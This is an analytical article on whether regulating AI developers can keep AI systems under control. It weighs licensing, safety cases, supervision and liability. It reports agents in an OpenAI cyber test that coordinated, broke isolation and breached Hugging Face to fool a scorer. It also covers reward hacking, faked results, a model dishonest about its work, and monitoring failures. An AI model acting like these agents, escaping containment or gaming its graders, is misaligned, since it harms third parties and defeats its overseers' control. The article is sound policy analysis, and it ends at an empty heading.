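# Whether regulating AI developers can secure control of AI systems

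## Regulating a company and controlling a system

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly places duties on developers, the companies or other bodies that train AI models and decide how to test, secure and release them. Governments regulate developers because a law cannot give orders to a computer program. A developer may have to publish its safety plans, admit auditors, apply for a licence or pay for harm. Many older industries follow similar rules without special difficulty because they know how to do what the rules require, as a dairy knows how to pasteurise milk. An AI developer, however, can obey every rule and still not know how to make its system behave as intended.

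Even people who favour regulation therefore disagree about whether such duties can keep AI systems under human control. The dispute is mainly about frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, and agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, code or accounts.

### What a developer decides

A frontier model begins as a very large set of numbers, its parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters until the model predicts that text well. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a grader, usually another program, scores the results. Training then strengthens whatever led to high scores.

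The developer also tests what the model can do, both during and after training. Tests for dangerous skills such as hacking often run with the safeguards off, because the safeguards would hide the skill. Staff may meanwhile use the model inside the company, and some models are never released. A developer that releases a model can either keep it on its own servers and sell access, with filters and monitoring in place, or publish its parameters (open weights). Once the parameters are published, anyone can run or alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

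The company chooses the data, the tasks, the graders, the tests and the barriers around them, the staff who get access, and the form and date of release. A law can regulate any of these choices. But the company does not directly choose the behaviour that training produces. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gives an example in a technical report from August 2026. An agent in training had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to access the original and handed in a copy. OpenAI had chosen the task and the grader, but when the grader rewarded the copy, training strengthened a habit that nobody at OpenAI had chosen. This is called reward hacking, which means that a model earns the reward in a way its designers did not intend.

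### Control, alignment and loss of control

Control is people's ability to keep a system within the limits they set, and to correct or stop it, whatever its goals are. A system is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend.

An agent that writes software for a company might come out of training with a tendency to fake its test results. The company still controls this misaligned agent if the agent works on a machine without a network connection, an engineer reads every change before anyone uses it, and the engineer can shut the agent down at any moment. An aligned agent, which pursues exactly what its developer intends, will refuse a customer's request for something the developer has ruled out, so the customer does not control it.

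The second case does not arise for the developer. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) call alignment with the developer sufficient but not necessary for control, since safety measures might also hold an unaligned system. They note that researchers disagree on whether any such measures would be enough for a highly capable system. A government's position is closer to the customer's. A model aligned with its developer gives the public control only to the extent that the public can accept the developer's intentions or the law can change them.

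Loss of control is a state in which a system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is costly or impossible. It can begin while agents are still doing what someone once asked of them. Security and AI practitioners interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) said that as agents prove useful, people check their work less carefully and hand over decisions they never meant to give away. Uuk and colleagues describe a scale by Stix and colleagues (2025) that runs from deviation, where the harm is small and easy to interrupt, through bounded loss of control, where the harm is severe but people can still interrupt it, to strict loss of control, where the harm is severe and hard to interrupt.

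How seriously to take the strict kind is contested. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could lead to it, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged the case "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. No study scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real use, and the models studied dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

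### The two links

Regulation can secure control of an AI system only if it changes what the developer does and those changes alter how the system behaves.

For the first link governments have five main instruments:

- Disclosure: the developer must publish or report its safety plans, test results or incidents.
- Audit: a body that the developer does not run examines its systems or safeguards.
- Licence: the developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model, perhaps on the strength of a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in its setting).
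- Liability: the developer pays for harm that its system causes.
- Prohibition: the law forbids a kind of system, or a way of building or using one.

All five act on people who can read a statute and fear a fine, not on the model itself. Bollinger and colleagues argue that current governance frameworks are poorly suited to loss of control in any case, because risk-based regulation assumes that someone can foresee the harm, and rules that improve with experience assume that people can recover from the first failure.

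In a hypothetical case, a law requires every developer to use a certain control method, 95% of developers comply, and the method works half the time. If there is no control without compliance, the law secures control in 0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5% of cases. A regulator with unlimited inspectors could raise compliance to 100%, which would raise the result to 50%. If engineers instead improved the method so that it worked 60% of the time, with compliance still at 95%, the result would be 57%.

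The assumption about firms that ignore the law is harsh, since some would take precautions anyway. Let *c* be the share of firms that comply, *m* the share of cases in which the method works, and *b* the share in which a firm that does not comply has control all the same. The share of cases under control is then

*c* × *m* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

With *b* at 20%, the original example gives 48.5% instead of 47.5%. Perfect compliance still gives 50%, so the milder assumption makes enforcement worth less. In the opposite case, the method works 95% of the time but only half the firms comply. With *b* back at zero, the result is again 47.5%, but here inspectors are needed because the problem is compliance.

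An average like this may also be too lenient. If a single failure could be irreversible, the relevant measure is the probability that no system fails. If ten developers each have one system and comply perfectly, and failures are independent, a method that works half the time has a 0.5^10 chance, or about one in a thousand, of keeping all ten systems under control.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test called ExploitGym. The test measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with the usual cyber safeguards off, in an environment meant to have no route to the internet. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, about 95% of the agents involved ran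 on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

The agents were supposed to work alone, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks that could not be done. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Between July 11 and 13, the agents obtained Hugging Face's production credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

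The two investigations differ on what the agents wanted. According to OpenAI, they wanted to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, METR put about 60% in that group and about 30% in the group looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts, but it warns that the two motives often overlap. These figures are rough because an AI model classified the agents and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. The investigators relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them. In both accounts the agents wanted a passing score, and neither investigation found that they aimed to harm Hugging Face.

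In the transcripts, the agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one of them reasoned. A few held back from particular steps, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it counted as social engineering. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

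Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, cut off the agents' access on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it had called in law enforcement by then. It still did not know whose agents they were. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. On July 19 OpenAI received an alert that agents were attacking its internal systems. Staff began to stop the test about five and a half hours later, connected it with the Hugging Face breach on July 20 and told the public on July 21.

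People lost control of the agents and then recovered it. On the scale above, this looks like a case between a deviation and a bounded loss of control. The two companies' defences do not fully explain the recovery, because a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, and METR could not find out why. The episode was not isolated, as METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

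### Whose failure it was

Three of the failures were the company's. First, OpenAI failed to isolate the test. It had put several barriers around the test, and the agents got past them. OpenAI now says that such barriers must be independent of one another, on the assumption that any one may fail.

Monitoring also failed. OpenAI had a system to monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but used it mostly on its staff's everyday coding and much less on research runs. OpenAI estimates that the version it has since deployed would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

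OpenAI's response is the hardest of the three to excuse. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to the test, and the staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over a piece of internal software with administrator rights. OpenAI repaired the damage and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating with one another.

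All of this comes from OpenAI's own account. METR's terms of reference excluded the safeguards and the response, and OpenAI set the dates under review and could redact non-public material. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. An outsider can therefore compare two investigations of what the agents did, but must rely on OpenAI's account of its own conduct.

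The agents' conduct was a failure of the system, because they pursued the score by means they recognized in their own reasoning as out of bounds. OpenAI was also partly responsible, since its training had rewarded similar conduct. Its later reviews found that cheating and probing systems outside the task became more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model. OpenAI discovered this only when it reviewed the records after the break-in.

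A law would have to address the two kinds of failure differently. A duty to halt a test when agents leave their limits could have applied on June 27, and OpenAI would have known how to obey it. That duty would have had to cover models that a company does not release, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model. A duty to build agents that do not cheat would be harder to obey. OpenAI says that reward hacking is present in every current frontier language model, including its own, and that it aims to make the behaviour rarer and to catch it when it occurs.

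## The case for supervising and licensing developers

Supporters of rules that apply before any harm occurs start from how much the developer decides. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Claude developer Anthropic, writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what happens inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back, or has to, when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. If the risk depends on the developer's choices, a law that changes those choices can also change the risk.

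OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in supports him. Four months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how the company had restructured its research systems. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, keeps them in sandboxes (closed environments) inside virtual machines, and cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet. It monitors all internal use of models with tools. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. None of these steps required a discovery about alignment. OpenAI says it relies on barriers during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. The company could have taken most of these steps before the break-in, and a law could have required it to.

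Developers also choose whether to release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the company telling the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had failed to make the model behave as intended, but it could still keep the model from the public.

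Companies might make such choices without a law, but those that do lose ground to competitors. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist who has long warned about AI, told Fortune (2026) that he believes the chief executive of every main AI company "wants to disarm". None can do it alone, he said, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief executive. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) reports that one of those executives had told Russell much the same in person. A rule that binds every developer removes this disadvantage. Amodei also wants compliance to be compulsory because a single company that ignores safety could endanger the public however careful the others are, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

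In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that Amodei asserts but never shows that careful work can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that they will do so for much more capable ones. The argument from choices is therefore well supported where a developer already knows of a measure that works and has not taken it, as was true of OpenAI in June 2026, but for later systems it depends on a forecast that careful work will reduce the risk enough.

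### Which companies the law should cover

A law on developers has to define which developers it covers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, applied to developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and an amendment added a minimum cost of $100 million. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that coverage should be based on the company instead of the model, which they call entity-based regulation. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

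They first object that the proxy used in model-based triggers becomes less reliable over time. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the California threshold. Such models also do better when they have more time to think, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

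The count of training computation is also hard to define. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, and legislators would have to decide whether to count the computation used to produce that data. Training runs often crash and restart from an earlier point, so legislators would also have to decide whether to count the repeated work. Whatever they decide, companies will have a way to keep a model just under the threshold, so regulators will have a reason to audit their calculations.

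A law could cover any model that shows a dangerous trait, such as a tendency to deceive, instead of relying on a proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would reward ignorance, since a developer that never looked for deception would never come under the law. They also point to risks that don't come from any single model, such as a rival state stealing an algorithm, a badly vetted employee sabotaging a safety system, or hundreds of small models working together on something none could do alone. The Hugging Face break-in happened a year after their paper and fits their argument well, since the agents pooled their findings and most ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

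The other familiar option is to regulate uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies using AI in decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. The drafters defined "decision" so broadly that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm. The bill would also have put the burden on people who can do little about the risk. If training has given a model a tendency to deceive, its users will seldom be able to detect it, and it makes little sense to place a duty on users when they are the ones the model might defraud.

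Spending is easier to check than any of these things, and it changes more slowly than the technology. Companies might split themselves up to stay under the spending threshold, but courts already know how to treat such linked companies as one in banking and labour law, and with only five to ten frontier firms in the United States, a split would be obvious. A more serious weakness is that dangerous capabilities may spread to firms far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to that.

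Legislators have so far preferred thresholds based on revenue rather than spending. According to Lawfare, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act reserve duties for companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. A laboratory with wealthy backers and no products to sell could spend $3 billion on a frontier model and still fall below a revenue threshold, but the Carnegie text would cover it.

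### Banks rather than drugs

Drug regulators mostly approve products, whereas bank supervisors monitor firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is closer to banking. A drug takes years to develop, and its maker can rarely make a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight if its internal processes fail.

A model that runs on a developer's servers still depends on the firm after release. The developer may connect it to new tools or change its filters. Outsiders look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, or plant instructions on web pages for an agent to read. A certificate issued at release would soon be out of date. This applies less to open-weight models, because a developer that has published a model's parameters has about as much control over it as a drug company has over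 a pill already sold. For these models, approval before release matters more than supervision afterwards.

The Carnegie paper describes a range of duties without endorsing any. Under the lightest, a developer would disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying, and would also report big decisions made between disclosures. Because this duty covers every model the company holds, nobody has to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. Stricter versions would require a written risk management protocol, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would copy nuclear power regulation, with operating licences, constant inspection and security clearances for staff.

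Dean Ball himself has since asked for very little of this. *Be It Enacted*, a draft federal law from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, would require large spenders to disclose how they test for and reduce frontier risks, but would not regulate development itself. Courts would deal with harm under existing common law, and states could not pass certain kinds of AI law for three years. Advocates of licensing can use the Carnegie paper's account of whom to regulate, but they need another argument for requiring a licence.

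### Russell's licence

In a Guardian column of June 17, 2026, Stuart Russell called for a licensing regime with minimum safety standards that developers would have to meet before they build and release frontier systems, according to AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026). He also called for outside checks and hard limits on some dangerous capabilities, according to a summary by AInauten, an AI news site. He urged governments to act before a disaster forces them to.

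His argument is mainly about the burden of proof. Under most consumer law, a product stays on sale until someone shows that it is dangerous, and a company that breaks the rules is penalised afterwards. Under a licence, the product stays off the market until its maker shows that it is safe, as with a new building or aircraft. The two systems reach the same result when the evidence is clear but differ when nobody knows whether a product is safe, which is usually the case with frontier AI.

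Russell would demand stronger proof for worse harms. He has suggested that society might tolerate a system that impersonates a human once a month. For human extinction, he would set the limit at perhaps 1 in 100 million per year, which he contrasts with talk of a 20% risk. Spread evenly over twenty years, a 20% risk is about 1.1% per year, roughly a million times his limit. Even a risk of 1 in 10,000 over the same period is about 1 in 200,000 per year, or 500 times his limit.

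Developers reply that nobody knows how to meet such a standard, so a government cannot reasonably impose it. Russell regards their ignorance as grounds for refusing the licence, arguing that the rest of humanity has no duty to accept the risk if a company cannot show that its product is safe enough. This is a strong argument for making developers, rather than the public, bear the consequences of that ignorance. But it does not solve the engineering problem of how to meet the standard, and if no developer ever could, the licence would amount to a ban.

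Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes a milder version, modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test each powerful model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model if the assessment showed unacceptable risk. Diario TI reports that his November essay extends that power to training and to use inside the company. As worded, the proposal has the government act when an assessor finds a danger, so a model whose risk nobody could measure would presumably go ahead, whereas Russell would stop it.

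### A safety case, step by step

Whoever must prove that an AI system is safe needs a way to present the argument. One way is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to older safety-critical industries.

A developer wants a coding agent to spend three months repairing the company's own software. The agent runs on machines with no network connection, and nothing leaves them except the code it submits.

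The developer begins with a claim, which must be precise enough for someone to refute, so "the agent is safe" is too vague. The claim here is that, in this setting and over these three months, the agent has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful change into the company's live software.

Harmful code can get out only as a submission. A monitoring program inspects every submission, and then an engineer reads it. If either catches a harmful change, staff shut the agent down permanently, so it gets no second attempt. The chance of harm is therefore no greater than the chance that the program and the engineer both miss the same change.

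The developer then offers evidence for each step. Security testers spent three weeks trying to break out of the machines and failed. They also planted 400 harmful changes among ordinary ones. The program missed 20 of them (5%), and the engineers, who did not see the program's results, missed 8 (2%). Multiplying the two rates gives 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, the 1 in 1,000 that the developer claimed.

A reviewer from outside the team, attempting a rebuttal, asks for a list of the missed changes and finds that 5 of the 8 the engineers missed were also among the 20 the program missed. The multiplication wrongly assumed that the two checks fail independently, when some subtle changes escaped both. The same 5 of the 400 changes got past both checks, a rate of 1.25%, which is more than twelve times the claimed figure.

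The developer could repair the case by adding a barrier that fails for different reasons, such as running each change for a week on a copy of the software. It could also restrict the agent to code that cannot do serious damage, or concede the 1.25% figure and argue that the harm would be small enough to accept. Under a licensing law, the regulator would decide whether the repaired case was good enough, and the approval would cover only this agent in this setting. If the company later connected the machines to a network, it would need a new case.

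### OpenAI's training rules and Amodei's evaluators

OpenAI, whose own barriers had failed in July, now favours something similar. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

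*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by the journalist 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The safety case must cover the training, the barriers around the model, and live monitoring. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff leave a high-priority alert unanswered past a deadline. If someone finds a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must start a plan to pause every run it affects.

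The events of the summer are a rough test of these rules. The automatic pause would not have helped on June 27, because on-call staff did answer the alert and wrongly advised that the test could continue. The rule about new problems might well have helped on July 5, when responders found that agents had taken over software with administrator rights. That discovery would have invalidated any case that relied on the agents staying inside their environment.

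However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so the procedure is like a licence that the applicant grants itself. Mowshowitz judged that the rules, if fully implemented, would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it stood, but said he did not know whether they would be enough.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks every frontier company to give a team of third-party evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. He cites bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff as a precedent. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he writes that the evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

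Such access would fill a gap in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, since the investigation's terms excluded OpenAI's own conduct. An evaluator already working in OpenAI's offices in late May could have learned at the same time as OpenAI's team that agents were using a message board, and might have told the company's leaders what they had failed to grasp. This is a guess, since OpenAI's employees had the same facts and did not stop the test. Unlike them, however, the evaluator would have a duty to report and no stake in the schedule.

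Anthropic voluntarily promised this access in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Anthropic had evaluators at work by the end of November. Amodei wants a law to make the practice compulsory, which matters to outsiders because a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation.

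### Principles or detailed rules

A legislator who accepts all this must still decide how specific to be. The law could set detailed rules about what developers do, such as a ban on connecting frontier training runs to the live internet, or principles about the results they must achieve, such as keeping the agents they train within the limits the developer has set.

Inspectors can check a rule quickly, and companies know in advance what will pass. But a rule covers only what its drafters thought of. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. An inspector with a checklist of approved restrictions might have passed the company the day before. The principle would have put OpenAI in breach, though an inspector might have found out only after the agent had got out.

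The main argument for principles is that the field is young. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that premature regulation could be ill-conceived and that mature knowledge of the risks might take decades. He advised against both imposing detailed rules and waiting. He wanted policymakers to encourage companies to adopt rough safety practices early and revise them often, much as a software firm releases a basic product and improves it. Amodei says that Anthropic had similar worries and at first supported only disclosure laws, because a detailed law written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding tests.

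Safety cases suit a law built on principles. The law sets the required result, the developer proposes how to achieve it, and the regulator judges whether the developer's safety argument holds. This gives the regulator wide discretion, so a company cannot be sure beforehand what will satisfy it, and the regulator can be too lenient with one applicant and too strict with another.

Amodei's outline for a law mixes the two approaches. It includes at least one precise rule, which would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, with an exemption for safety work. It would also stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match, but a qualified agency would set those levels. Under a comparable proposal from OpenAI, developers would have to show that their safeguards are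 adequate at each successive threshold. That proposal also leaves the threshold open, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Both plans leave the hardest decisions to the regulator, and critics doubt both its independence and its competence.

### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, raised this objection to Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who would control its kill switch. Le Pogam also expects the largest laboratories, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and then shut out competitors.

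The companies' behaviour gives some support to the case for regulation. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, sets out OpenAI's request for mandatory national safety requirements, and Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a standards body by early 2027. Companies might ask for regulation to keep rivals out, or equally because, as Russell says, none of them can slow down alone. The request looks the same either way, so the content of the rules is better evidence than the companies' enthusiasm for them.

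Advocates of regulation can fairly answer the charge that it shuts out rivals by pointing to the content of the proposed rules. A threshold of $1 billion in research spending would exempt every small start-up, and Amodei would also limit his law to frontier companies. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute that such thresholds spare them in practice. Amodei would also allow models to be blocked only over the four named risks, with protection against political favouritism. He would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one, so that a captured federal agency would not have the final decision.

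These replies do less to address the risk that an agency will go easy on the firms it supervises. With so few frontier developers, the regulator would depend on them for information and probably for recruits, and embedded evaluators would work alongside the people they judge. Asma Shora, a visiting fellow at the University of Cambridge, argues in the Hindustan Times that private auditors such as METR are open to conflicts of interest and see only what the company lets them see. She writes that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in struggled to get the full data and could not question the model involved. She wants access that companies cannot withdraw, and public funding so that oversight does not remain a private arrangement between laboratories and non-profits. Both measures would make evaluators harder to pressure, but neither would prevent them from gradually becoming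 more lenient because they share offices and career prospects with the developers' staff.

### Expertise

The second doubt is whether officials would understand what they regulate. Advocates of regulation largely concede this problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan refer to the government's "dearth of technical expertise", and Amodei agrees with economists that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs.

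The design of the law can partly make up for an agency's lack of technical expertise. An official can check a firm's accounts against a spending threshold without knowing anything about machine learning. Because the threshold covers few firms, the agency can concentrate its few experts on them. It also learns about the technology from what firms must disclose. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this learning perhaps the main purpose of regulation for now. Amodei suggests that the government could also authorise and inspect private testing organisations, and so draw on people it could not hire itself.

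Shora argues that the burden of proof should fall on companies because only they hold the models and the records. Regulators cannot foresee everything a model will do, she writes, but they can require companies to demonstrate safety and penalise them for hiding failures. Officials might recognise a bad argument that an agent is safe even if they could never build a safe one themselves.

That is true up to a point. In the invented case above, the reviewer needed only some statistics and the right to demand the list, not secret knowledge of the agent, to see that the two checks might miss the same changes. Other flaws would be harder to find, such as planted changes that looked nothing like what the agent would write. An agency that cannot tell a sound case from a merely well-presented one must either refuse everybody or trust the applicant. If developers bear the burden of proof, the regulator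 does not have to invent the method of control, but it still needs staff who can recognise when a developer has not found one.

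## The case for company engineering backed by liability

Some people would leave the engineering to developers and make them pay when it fails, because officials may be able to judge an accident even if they cannot judge a safety argument. The government would not need to know how to contain an agent or train one that does not cheat. Courts would only have to establish who caused a harm and what it cost. Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers are far better placed than regulators to balance safety against innovation, because they know their own systems. He would make them pay for whatever harm they cause so that they use that knowledge.

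*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, gives other reasons to doubt that a government can direct the work. Developers' methods are public knowledge, anyone can rent the chips, and a data centre training a dangerous model looks from outside like one forecasting the weather. A laboratory that disliked its supervisors could also move abroad. Koonin proposes record-keeping rather than liability. American laboratories would keep detailed records of capabilities, tests and incidents, which a government body could inspect in confidence. Moving abroad would also weaken a claim for damages because, as Weil admits, courts struggle to collect from a developer with few assets in the country where the harm occurs.

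People who want developers to be legally responsible for harm disagree about how much of the necessary law already exists. Jensen Huang thinks existing law is enough. Lina Khan wants prosecutors and regulators to enforce it now and Congress to add to it. Weil and two US senators want to strengthen liability.

### Huang's engineering problem

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train and run the largest AI models. At the Dreamforce conference in mid-September 2026, he said that market forces were already at work and "we don’t need any new laws, we don’t need new regulations". He said developers should run as fast as they can, but pause whenever they feel that a system is not in control (Ingham, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*).

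Huang went into more detail a week later in an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times. Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that he saw two engineering problems in the Hugging Face break-in: containment, meaning that testers must isolate their agents properly, and alignment, by which he meant making clear to a program what it must not do in pursuit of its goal. 董 reports in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决* that Huang sees AI as software with an objective and no will of its own. Huang told Klein that if laboratories said they had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

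Events support his account of containment, since OpenAI's repairs after the break-in used techniques that engineers already had. His account of alignment is less convincing, because the agents recognised that the attack was off limits and carried on. It is easy to tell an agent what it must not do, but nobody yet knows how to make it comply reliably.

Huang's comparison with chips has the same weakness. He said that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, whereas most AI laboratories put 80% into capability, and he expects the laboratories' balance to flip. But engineers can check a chip against a specification of what each circuit should do, and nobody has written a complete specification of how an agent should behave. More testing would still help, although people could not do much of it by hand. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate hearing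 that agents do too much work, too fast, for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

Klein cited a letter in which more than 1,300 laboratory employees said that competition keeps each company from slowing down alone. Huang disagreed. "These are companies with agency," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, and any of them can decline to launch an unsafe product. OpenAI did that with GPT-6.1 Astra. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, so a company can lose control of a model in its own laboratory even if it follows Huang's advice not to ship an unsafe product.

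It is also unclear who would shut a laboratory that refused to close. Some authority would need the power to act before anyone was harmed, but market forces do not provide one, and lawsuits usually come after the harm. Huang does support third-party safety auditors. He told Klein that he has nothing against laws and regulations, and that the country has plenty of them: "Apply it."

Nvidia has a large stake in this dispute. The $5 trillion company has profited from the race to build more powerful models, and Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* describes it as a major partner and supplier to both OpenAI and Anthropic. A slowdown would probably cost Nvidia sales, but more testing would not, and Huang expects the computing power used for evaluation to grow perhaps tenfold. He told Axios that some companies hope for regulations that work to their own advantage, but Nvidia's hope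 for no regulations could be just as self-interested. His support for closing laboratories runs against Nvidia's interest, but he would close them only if they say that containment is impossible.

### Enforcing the law that exists

Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, agrees with Huang that AI companies already have laws to obey. In an op-ed after the White House accord of September 29, 2026, she lists product liability for defective goods, tort law against negligent or reckless conduct, and consumer protection law against companies that injure people by failing to take precautions. Executives may be personally liable, and criminal law covers the worst conduct. She wants state and federal enforcers to immediately hold executives accountable for the break-ins.

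Unlike Huang, she doesn't think this is enough. She says Congress should also consider mandatory testing of advanced systems, independent supervision, and breaking up the largest companies. She distrusts self-regulation because of what happened at Meta, which began to set up its own oversight around 2018. She writes that jury trials have since revealed that the company was concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. Much of her programme beyond lawsuits belongs with the case for supervision.

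Courts have not been receptive to companies that blame their software. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that American agency law treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. When Air Canada argued in 2024 that its website chatbot was responsible for its own bad answer, a tribunal held the airline to what the chatbot had told a customer. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told a congressional panel in October 2026 that "the lawyers aren’t coming for the model; they’re coming for your company," according to Keith's *Panel* (2026).

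A California law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil suit by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Les Leopold notes in Common Dreams that the law does not make the company automatically liable. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case, and the company can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the victim was partly at fault.

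### Making liability stricter

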